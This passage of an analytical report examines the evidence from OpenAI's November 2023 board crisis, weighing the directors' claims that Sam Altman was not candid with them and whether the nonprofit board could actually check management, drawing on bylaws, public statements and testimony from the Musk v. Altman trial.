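# The November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis: Evidence on Candor and Nonprofit Control

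## The board, its powers and the two questions

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode drew attention well beyond the company because the board belonged to a charity. OpenAI's founders had set up a structure in which directors who answered to no investor could overrule a business worth tens of billions of dollars, and the dismissal tested that structure more severely than anything before it.

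Two disputes have continued since. The first is whether Altman misled the directors or kept from them things they needed to know. The second is whether the board could stop a commercial decision that the company's managers wanted to carry out. Proof that Altman deceived the directors would not show that the board was a real safeguard, and the board's collapse does not show that its complaint was weak.

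### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) to California's charity registry, bars any part of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. The nonprofit could therefore accept donations but could not promise anyone a return. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and announced OpenAI LP, a new company that it called "capped-profit".

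Investors and employees could hold stakes in OpenAI LP, but the payout on each stake was capped. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. The charity's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout. Investors and employees signed paperwork that stated, in a large purple box at the top, that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in.

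Microsoft became OpenAI's most important outside investor. It first invested $1 billion, with its share of future profits capped at 100 times that amount, according to The Fletcher School. By November 2023 it had invested $13 billion but still had no seat on the board, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft held a minority of the capped-profit company, by then called OpenAI Global, LLC, and a holding company owned by employees and other investors held the majority. The terms stayed as strict after OpenAI added these layers. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed an affiliate whose members included OpenAI staff, has a boxed warning on its first page that puts the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit" and adds that the company may never make one.

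The directors' own duty is less clear. Under OpenAI's charter, the organisation's primary fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, "is to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), which analysed the affair two months later, noted that a nonprofit's directors still owe the ordinary duties of any director, and that loyalty normally requires them to be free of conflicts of interest. The firm saw no sign of such a conflict, unless the directors had acted mainly to keep themselves in office. Humanity has no vote to remove directors, and Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business whom Fortune interviewed that week, said the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". This arrangement lasted, with changes of detail, until a restructuring in October 2025.

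### Six directors and one bylaw

The board of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had six members in November 2023. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

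OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the dismissal described a majority of the board as independent and said the independent directors held no equity. Independent directors became a majority only after the dismissal, when they held three of the four remaining seats. Before it, they held three of six, so they needed the vote of an OpenAI employee to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had already resigned from the board. Had they stayed, the board would have had nine directors, and the four votes to remove Altman would have been one short of a majority.

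Four directors could act without warning the other two because the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 also made the directors the corporation's "members", a separate legal capacity with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Members could remove a director "with or without cause". They could do so by written consent, with no meeting, prior notice or formal vote, as long as enough of them signed to make up the majority that a meeting would have needed. Had the four acted as a board, they would have had to alert the others. The bylaws required 48 hours' notice to every director before a special meeting, even when the notice went by telephone or email, and let the board act in writing without a meeting only if every director consented.

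Four directors' signatures were enough to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. The remaining four then made up the whole board and could remove the chief executive by unanimous written consent, because the bylaws let the board dismiss any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's employment contract. This sequence is an inference from the bylaws, not from a record of what the directors signed that day.

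The January 2016 bylaws need to be read with some caution. They limit the board to seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had probably amended them by then. The certificate of incorporation, filed a month before the bylaws took effect, even provides that the corporation shall have no members. During the crisis, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* nevertheless treated the bylaws as the source of the directors' right to add or remove one another by majority, and concluded that the board had always been answerable only to itself.

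All of this is formal power, meaning what the bylaws and the law allowed the directors to do. Effective control means the decisions they could make and sustain, given how staff, investors and Microsoft were likely to respond. The board had nearly complete formal power. It managed the corporation, or directed those who did, and the chief executive ran the business "subject to control of the Board".

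### Five days in November

- 17 November (Friday): The board told Altman of his removal on a video call and announced it within the hour. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of it a minute before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, who had lost his seat and the chairmanship but was supposed to stay on as an employee, resigned hours later, as Fortune (2023) reported.
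- 18 November: The directors discussed resigning and bringing Altman back, without reaching a deal.
- 19 November: Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices. The board instead named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive.
- 20 November: Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group. Staff began signing a letter that threatened mass resignation unless the board stepped down; 745 of about 770 employees eventually signed, Sutskever among them.
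- 21 November: The two sides agreed on Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay.
- 22 November: Altman was chief executive again, after pressure from staff, investors and Microsoft. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

The board's short announcement on the 17th is the only full account of its reasons that it published that week. According to the text that OpenAI published, the directors had carried out a review and found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". This had made it harder for them to do their job, and they had lost confidence in his leadership. They gave no example. Taken literally, the charge could rest on a single serious lapse, but dismissing a chief executive on the spot for it implies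 something more like a pattern.

In a message to employees over the weekend, the company said the firing did not result from "malfeasance" or anything to do with its finances or business, according to Fortune (2023). But the company had every reason to write this to keep its staff and customers calm. The message rules out, at most, that the people who drafted it knew of fraud, and a chief executive can withhold information from a board without stealing anything.

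### What would count as an answer

Candor means giving the board accurate and sufficiently complete information, whether or not it asks. The last condition matters because directors will not ask to see a document they do not know exists. Under the 2016 bylaws, directors could rely in good faith on officers' reports and inspect the corporation's books and records. Even with those rights, a board of part-time outsiders depends on what the chief executive chooses to volunteer.

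A document or first-hand account would be evidence that Altman failed this standard if it showed that he told a director something he knew was false, or that he withheld a fact relevant to a board decision and nobody else told the board. Minutes, emails or board papers showing that the directors had the information in time would count in Altman's favor. So would evidence that he didn't know the fact himself, or believed what he told them. Complaints about how he treated his staff are weaker evidence either way. They may show a habit of evasiveness, but a manager who is evasive with subordinates may still be honest with his board.

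A board checks a decision when it changes, delays or stops something management would otherwise have done. Evidence that the board could do this must include a plan that managers meant to pursue, an objection from the directors, and a different outcome that lasted. Evidence against would be a launch or contract that went ahead over the board's objection, before the board heard of it, or after the board gave way under pressure. A long record of approvals does not help, because the minutes would look the same whether the board agreed with every decision or had no power to stop any of them.

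Suppose a company plans to release a product on 1 March. In January the chief executive gives the directors every test result, including the bad ones, and they vote to postpone. The engineers then threaten to quit and the main investor threatens to hire them, so the directors withdraw their vote and the product comes out on schedule. The chief executive was candid with the board, but the board could not check him.

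In another version of the story, the chief executive hides the bad results, an engineer mentions them to a director at dinner, and the board orders a three-month delay that everyone obeys. Here the check worked even though candor failed. If the engineer also keeps quiet, the product ships, the directors don't object because they never learn of the results, and no one finds out whether the company would have obeyed an order to delay. The real board described this last case when it complained that Altman's conduct was hindering its work. If the complaint was true, some decisions escaped the board because it was uninformed rather than weak, and those two problems have different remedies.

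Writing in Fortune's newsletter while the outcome was still open, Mathews (2023) argued that if the board asked Altman to return and then resigned, it would prove that his structure had failed, because OpenAI would not have stayed free of the large corporation that funded it. Most of what she described did happen. These events are strong evidence about effective control over a board's largest decision, who runs the company, but weaker evidence about control over ordinary commercial decisions. Staff who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might not have resigned over a delayed product, and a board that cannot dismiss a popular leader may still be able to refuse him a contract. The events are not evidence about whether Altman had told the directors the truth.

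### The lawsuit and the value of the testimony

Little of the evidence came out at the time. OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's inquiry in March 2024, and Toner began to describe the board's reasons publicly that May. The richest source is Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over a different dispute. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the nonprofit board in February 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused the two men of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. The case allowed lawyers to take depositions, which are sworn testimony given before trial in response to questions from lawyers for both sides. The trial, held in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, included three weeks of testimony.

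On 18 May a jury of nine took about two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims that day, DW reported, and adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May.

Musk lost because the jury found that he had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, has the fullest account of the verdict form. Jurors had to decide first whether each claim was too late. They answered yes, so the form instructed them to skip the questions about wrongdoing. They also never reached the allegation that Microsoft had aided the breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats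 Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Some coverage described the defendants as "not liable", which is correct about the result but misleading if it suggests that a court had examined their conduct and cleared it.

The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been candid with the board. A verdict on the merits would not have settled this either, because the jurors would have been judging whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Musk had left the board more than five years before it dismissed Altman. The case's contribution is its testimony, which the ruling on a filing deadline does not undermine. According to Mondaq, Musk had announced an appeal but had not filed a notice of one as of August 2026, and antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending.

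Sworn testimony still has to be weighed. An oath discourages lying, and cross-examination can expose gaps, but a witness may be repeating what a colleague told her, in which case her oath supports only the claim that she heard it. A note written in October 2023 is less affected by hindsight than a recollection in 2025, though its writer may have been building a case. The board's own announcement was a firsthand account made at the time, but it was unsworn, and the board was defending a step it had just taken.

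Everyone also had something at stake. Altman was defending his position and reputation, Musk owns a competing AI company, and the independent directors, though they held no equity, had reason to defend their own judgment. Under the Aestas agreement, departing members who did not sign a release of claims within 60 days lost their units, and OpenAI's exit terms also included non-disparagement agreements until these became public in May 2024. A former employee's silence in those months is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to complain about. The most useful evidence is an admission against the speaker's own interest, or a document from 2023 that matches the account of someone who had no part in writing it.

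## What the directors who dismissed Altman have said

Toner and McCauley have explained the dismissal several times, at first in single sentences, then with examples, and finally under oath. D'Angelo, the only independent director who stayed on the board, has left the explaining to them. Toner and McCauley cite three incidents that bear directly on Altman's candor: the launch of ChatGPT, the ownership of OpenAI's investment fund, and a quarrel over a research paper.

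### From single sentences to sworn testimony

Toner first commented on her own in a post on X on 29 November 2023. She wrote that the decision had concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. In March 2024, when OpenAI published its summary of the law firm's inquiry, she and McCauley issued a short joint statement in which they called deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight unacceptable. Neither statement included an example.

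On 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley gave a fuller account in The Economist, arguing that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They wrote that long-standing patterns in Altman's behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and that several senior leaders had privately accused him of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying". On 28 May, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. She named the three incidents and added that he had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Murati's complaints also touch on safety processes.

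Lawyers in Musk v. Altman then questioned both women in 2025. The court unsealed parts of their depositions in January 2026 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), and jurors watched video excerpts on 6 and 7 May. So the testimony that made headlines in 2026 was months old, and both women had given it after publicly committing to a version of events.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. She said that in explaining the dismissal, the directors had spoken of "'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the pattern concerned his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight.

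McCauley's account, which Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom, was similar. She described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had brought to the board. She spoke of repeated crises caused by Altman's behavior and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. McCauley is a first-hand witness to those doubts, but her description of the company's culture relied on what executives had told her. She also recounted reports that Altman and Brockman had called employees and told them there had been "an evil coup". Those calls came after the dismissal, so they cannot have been a reason for it.

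D'Angelo voted with them, but no comparable account from him is publicly known. Heath's list of the main figures whose depositions the court unsealed includes Toner and McCauley but not him, and press reports of the trial rely on those two and Sutskever for the directors' reasons. Toner said on the podcast that all four directors who fired Altman had concluded they could not believe what he told them. That includes D'Angelo, but it is her description of his thinking.

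Adam D'Angelo's later conduct is hard to interpret. He remained a director when the new board declared its full confidence in Altman in March 2024. He may have changed his mind about the evidence, or he may have accepted a result he couldn't alter and decided he was more useful inside. As a sitting director, he also had a duty to keep board business confidential, which constrained Toner and McCauley less after they left. His silence is therefore not evidence for or against their account. His testimony would be the most useful of the three, since he served on the board both before and after the dismissal.

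### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported her saying that the whole board had learned of the launch through social media.

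Two other directors support her account. McCauley testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

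Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and is the mother of four of his children. On the day of the dismissal she sent Altman a friendly text saying that she hoped he was all right and that she had no idea what was going on. The text suggests that in 2023 she did not see the launch as proof of bad character. It doesn't contradict her testimony, though, because she had left the board months earlier and might have liked him despite the launch.

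In these accounts, "the board" can only mean its six outside members at the time, since the other members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company releasing the product.

Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events at a United Nations technology summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024, two days after the podcast. He said ChatGPT had been a low-key research preview whose success nobody at OpenAI expected, and that it ran on a model that had already been available for about eight months. He also said management had talked a good deal with the board about its plans for releasing models. These statements are compatible with Toner's account, because the directors may have discussed a general release plan in the autumn of 2022 and still have learned from Twitter that a chatbot was out. Emails or board papers from that autumn could show whether the plan included ChatGPT. No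 such documents appear in reports of Toner's and McCauley's testimony on the launch.

OpenAI's board had a stronger claim than most to hear about ChatGPT's release, because it existed to judge whether the company's technology was serving humanity, and ChatGPT made that technology usable by anyone. Most boards approve strategy and budgets and leave individual releases to managers, who could reasonably have decided that a free preview of an existing model didn't need to be reported.

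David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board oversees its managers rather than doing their work, and that it is unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume their version of the facts. His principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether the directors should have been told about a research preview.

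The outside directors very likely heard nothing about the launch beforehand, but it is much less clear that Altman meant to keep it from them. Toner's view that he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" is an inference from the omission, and the directors kept him on for almost a year afterwards. The launch matters at least as much for the other dispute, over the board's ability to check management, because a board cannot delay a release it hears about only after the public does, whatever the reason it wasn't told.

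### Who owned the Startup Fund

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in 2021 as a $100 million fund for investing in young AI companies. The money came from Microsoft and other outside partners, and OpenAI described itself as the fund's manager, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board this, although he regularly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

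According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in the summer of 2023 one of the directors overheard a dinner party guest complaining that the fund's profits were not going to OpenAI's investors. The directors asked questions and learned over the following months that Altman owned the fund personally. Toner has said publicly that Altman didn't tell them, but the account of the dinner party comes from Hagey's reporting.

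This incident has the best documentary support of the three, because no one disputes who owned the fund. Axios reported the ownership in February 2024, and a filing with American securities regulators that spring showed that Altman had handed control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said that Altman had put in none of his own money and had no financial interest in the fund.

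Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman held investments. Altman testified that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he had recused himself from transactions as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. McCauley testified that directors had worried about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts. The two statements conflict only in general terms, and they do not show whether Altman and McCauley had the same transactions in mind. Altman's answer was about companies he had invested in, not the Startup Fund.

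A board would ordinarily expect to know about Altman's ownership of the fund. Directors need to know what their chief executive owns in any business connected with the company so that they can decide when he should stand aside, and under OpenAI's rules a director with a financial stake could lose his vote. If Altman drew no profit, his ownership was a smaller conflict than it first appears, but he still had legal control of a fund that carried OpenAI's name and backed companies likely to become its customers. Because OpenAI was publicly described as the fund's manager, an outside director would also have assumed that OpenAI owned it, which gave Altman more reason to correct the impression.

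The explanation may be innocent. Lawyers in a hurry may have chosen a convenient owner in 2021, and Altman may have considered it paperwork and forgotten it. A board paper from that year describing the structure would largely answer the complaint. Without one, the fund is the case of the three where the directors most clearly lacked a fact they should have had, and also the one where nobody has identified any harm.

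### The research paper and the attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023, Toner's research center at Georgetown published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with two colleagues about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. In one passage, the paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic, arguing that Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release had appeared to set off.

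The New York Times obtained an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, was investigating it. The complaint was reasonable to raise, because a director who criticises her own company in print gives its regulators and competitors something to quote, even if her argument is scholarly. But the email is evidence only of his anger, and the allegation that mattered to the board concerned what he did next.

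*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports trial testimony that Altman lied to another board member by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley knows whether she had said such a thing, and the director who spoke to Altman knows what he was told, but Toner has first-hand knowledge of neither. No recording or note of the conversation has emerged in the coverage of this testimony, so the accusation depends on how accurately that director repeated Altman's words when the directors compared notes.

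A false report of McCauley's view would have mattered because removing a director took four signatures. Altman and Brockman could have supplied two. If the director Altman was talking to believed that McCauley already agreed, that director's signature would have seemed to be the fourth. Nobody has produced evidence that Altman counted the votes this way.

The accusation has also become more serious over time. In late 2023 unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that Altman had "left a misleading perception" that another member thought Toner should leave. By May 2024 Toner was saying on the podcast that he had lied to other directors to push her off the board, and the trial report also describes a lie. Altman could have left a misleading perception without lying. If McCauley had told him that the paper was unhelpful, and he then remarked to a colleague that she was unhappy about Toner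 too, the colleague could have wrongly concluded that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. If he had claimed that McCauley wanted Toner out when she had said nothing of the kind, he would have been lying.

Altman's most specific reply came second-hand, from a person familiar with his thinking. That person told the journalist Charles Duhigg in December 2023 that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, which the bylaws allowed him to do, but denied attempting to manipulate the board. The reply did not address the disputed sentence about McCauley. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that at trial Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

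Toner was a party to this quarrel, and her belief that Altman schemed to remove her gives her a reason to judge his other conduct harshly. McCauley's seat was not under threat, so she is the better witness on this incident, and she supports the accusation.

### When a pattern is enough

On the podcast, Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, a point that critics of the dismissal often make. She argued that after years of such cases the directors no longer believed his explanations.

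A director can be right to stop relying on a chief executive after several omissions, even if none is damning by itself. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is habitually evasive, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns of an omission that an evasive executive would be three times as likely to commit as a busy but honest one. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. Two more omissions of the same weight would each triple the odds, bringing them to 27 to 9, or 75 percent.

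The multiplication works only if the incidents are independent. If all three reached her through one aggrieved colleague, she may have learned little more than that the colleague was aggrieved, and her estimate should stay near 25 percent. The directors' evidence meets this condition fairly well. They learned of the ChatGPT launch from Twitter and, on Hagey's account, of the fund from a stranger at dinner, both before Sutskever approached Toner. The claim about McCauley came from a conversation between Altman and a fellow director. But the directors weighed all of this together in the autumn of 2023, when they also had Sutskever's complaints, and people who have begun to distrust someone tend to reinterpret old events. Toner recalled being unsurprised in 2022, which suggests that her doubts began earlier, though she gave that testimony only in 2025.

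Neither Toner nor McCauley is reported to have compared the lapses they described with Altman's overall record of disclosure to the board. He had run the company since 2019 and must have reported to the board on hundreds of subjects. Three or four serious lapses would look different if he had otherwise disclosed matters fully and promptly than if he had volunteered little at a handful of meetings. McCauley's reference to repeated crises suggests the latter, but without dates or examples an outsider cannot count them.

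An argument from a pattern of behavior is strongest when the person has been warned. If the directors had told Altman after ChatGPT that they expected notice of every public release, and he had then released another product without telling them, carelessness would have been a much less plausible excuse. Reports of the two women's testimony describe no such formal warning.

Under the bylaws, the directors did not have to show cause to dismiss Altman, let alone prove it to a court's standard. Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties. Part-time directors who cannot check most of what a chief executive tells them must either trust him or replace him. A board can therefore reasonably act on a pattern that would not convince a jury that any one statement was a lie. That does not mean outsiders should accept the board's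 conclusion without knowing the incidents behind it, as the directors were asking staff and investors to do in November 2023.

The directors' reticence drew criticism. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella testified he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor and called the directors' handling of the affair "amateur city". Murati pressed them for fuller reasons, Khaleej Times reported. Altman told the jury that the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, and he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026). He also said he told the directors that they had chosen "a terrible way to execute" the decision, and that they replied it was too late to stop it, Lopatto (2026) reported.

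The directors had reasons to say little. Executives had complained in confidence, and a detailed accusation against a famous chief executive could lead to a lawsuit. Toner also explained on the podcast that they had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he learned of the plan. That explains their secrecy before the announcement, but not their silence in the days afterward, when Altman already knew. They had not learned about the ChatGPT launch or the ownership of the fund from a confidential informant, and could have described both in a few lines. They may have judged that each would sound petty alone, since a case built from small incidents is persuasive only when its audience sees most of them together.

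The directors' silence also weakened the evidence. If they had published a dated list of accusations that week, Altman would have had to answer each one while memories were fresh and emails were easy to find. They made specific accusations six months later, when they had lost their seats and both sides had reputations to protect. Altman's answers have accordingly stayed general. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that when Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to a plain yes.

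### Safety, or the reliability of information

From the announcement of 17 November 2023 to the depositions, the directors' central complaint remained that they could not supervise the company because they could not rely on what Altman told them. It appears in Toner's post that month, the joint statement, the article and both women's testimony. This consistency counts in their favor, since people who invent a justification afterwards often change it when circumstances change.

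The directors later added the three incidents and used stronger wording, moving from a lack of candor to deception and then to lying. A lack of candor covers honest omissions, and lying does not. Only one of the incidents, the dispute over McCauley's view, involves an accusation that Altman made a false statement about a particular fact. The fund comes close, because Toner contrasts Altman's silence about it with his repeated claim to have no financial interest in the company. The directors describe the ChatGPT incident as a failure to inform the board. Their public evidence supports the milder wording of 2023 better than the harsher wording that followed.

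The directors have not said that they fired Altman because they feared what OpenAI was building, as many commentators assumed in the week of the dismissal. Toner's post rejected the idea that they wanted to slow the company down. Shear, whom the board chose as chief executive, wrote on taking the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

In their accounts, safety is the reason accurate information mattered so much. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight of the for-profit business were growing just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Toner complained that the board had received inaccurate information about safety processes and so could not tell how well they worked, not that OpenAI had released a dangerous model. Proof that every model released before the dismissal was harmless would therefore not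 rebut the directors. The law firm's finding that concerns about product safety did not drive the dismissal does not rebut them either, since Toner had written much the same thing in November 2023.

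## Sutskever's memo and sworn testimony

After taking his concerns about Altman to Toner, Sutskever set them out in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. Lawyers questioned him about the memo under oath in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and again before the jury on 11 May 2026. Although he was a director and the company's chief scientist, he relied on Murati for most of what he described.

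### Two memos

After Sutskever had discussed Altman with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever could not remember when this happened or whether all three directors had asked together, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which contains 27 pages of a deposition at least 353 pages long. On the first page of his memo, he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

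Sutskever had given the directors this view before he wrote the memo, and they had told him they were concerned. He was therefore collecting support for a conclusion he had already reached, at the request of people inclined to agree. A director should support a serious charge, and he said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included. But someone whose colleagues ask for supporting screenshots has little reason to look for messages that weaken the charge.

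Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, which he called "a generalized concern". He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman, on learning of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave much the same reason for the directors' secrecy. Showing Altman the memo would have been reckless if he was as manipulative as the directors believed, but if he wasn't, it would have been the easiest way to find its mistakes. They could still have asked him single factual questions, such as whether a particular model had gone through a safety review, without revealing that a memo existed.

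Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman. He presumably sent it to the same three directors, since Brockman chaired the board. Musk's lawyers said they learned only at the deposition that a copy survived. Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had long known of the memo and had never asked for it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported that the magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered Sutskever to hand it over. Hixson reasoned that Musk's side had no basis for thinking the memo was available, because the public knew only that it was "self-deleting". He later declined to start contempt proceedings against Sutskever and set a deadline of 5 November 2025, according to CTech. MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on 31 October, writing that the board had reviewed the Brockman memo before it fired Altman.

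An order of this kind gives a document to the other side's lawyers, not to the public, and press reports of Sutskever's trial testimony do not describe what he wrote about Brockman. More is known about the memo on Altman, mainly from passages that lawyers read aloud at the deposition. Sutskever's lawyers had designated the deposition as highly confidential, and the parties had agreed to return their copies of the memo. Judging by the page numbers the lawyers mentioned, the published questioning touches on 11 of the memo's 52 pages.

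### At least a year

According to a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey, Sutskever had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him that claim, he agreed it was correct. He said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible until those directors left.

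Some coverage of his trial testimony went further than his deposition. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* opens with the claim that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board, and the headline of The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) repeats it. But Reuters also reported that he confirmed thinking about removal for at least a year, and Bloomberg Government described a year of thinking about his concerns. The deposition supports this milder version, since he collected the screenshots after his talks with the independent directors, at their request. A year of doubts followed by a quick search for evidence is less calculated than a year spent building a case, and it fits better with how little he checked.

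If Sutskever's memory is right, he was considering removal by November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the incidents in the memo happened later, so they cannot have caused his initial distrust. His answers also raise a question about his own conduct as a director, because they imply that for much of the following year he kept his doubts from colleagues who depended on insiders to know how the company was run.

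Sutskever had a practical reason to stay silent, since a failed attempt to remove Altman would have left Altman forewarned and in charge. He would also have had to persuade Toner and McCauley, whom he barely knew and rarely dealt with outside board meetings. He thought Toner's paper comparing OpenAI with Anthropic was a strange thing for a director to publish and close to "obviously inappropriate". He discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least once, supported it. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

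This matters for the disputed attempt to push Toner out. Her removal required four signatures, and Sutskever's support would have made three, with Altman's and Brockman's. It also means that he did not start out as Toner's ally, so his distrust of Altman is unlikely to have come from her. His main confidant was Murati. Reuters reported his testimony that the two had discussed Altman's behavior "for a long time" and then discussed removing Altman.

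### What he saw and what Murati told him

Sutskever said most, and perhaps all, of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. They included her written review of Altman and text messages between Altman and Brockman. The table sorts the claims that the lawyers raised in the published part of the deposition.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | What he did to check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to him and set Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, against him | First-hand for what Altman told him; the transcript gives no source for what Altman told Pachocki | He was a party to the dispute |
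| Altman would neither accept nor reject Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | Partly first-hand; the memo names Sutskever among those affected | He said he did not know the demands precisely |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati told him | He described no check |
| Altman lied to Murati about an executive's view of a safety review | Murati told him and supplied screenshots | He did not ask the executive |
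| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati supplied screenshots | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behavior | Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told Murati, who told Sutskever | He did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati told him | He did not ask Brockman |

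The Pachocki dispute is the best first-hand evidence. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have been deceiving them, or he may have changed his plan and explained it badly. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived it as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and the transcript contains no answer. Pachocki later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, so the dispute was also over Sutskever's own position.

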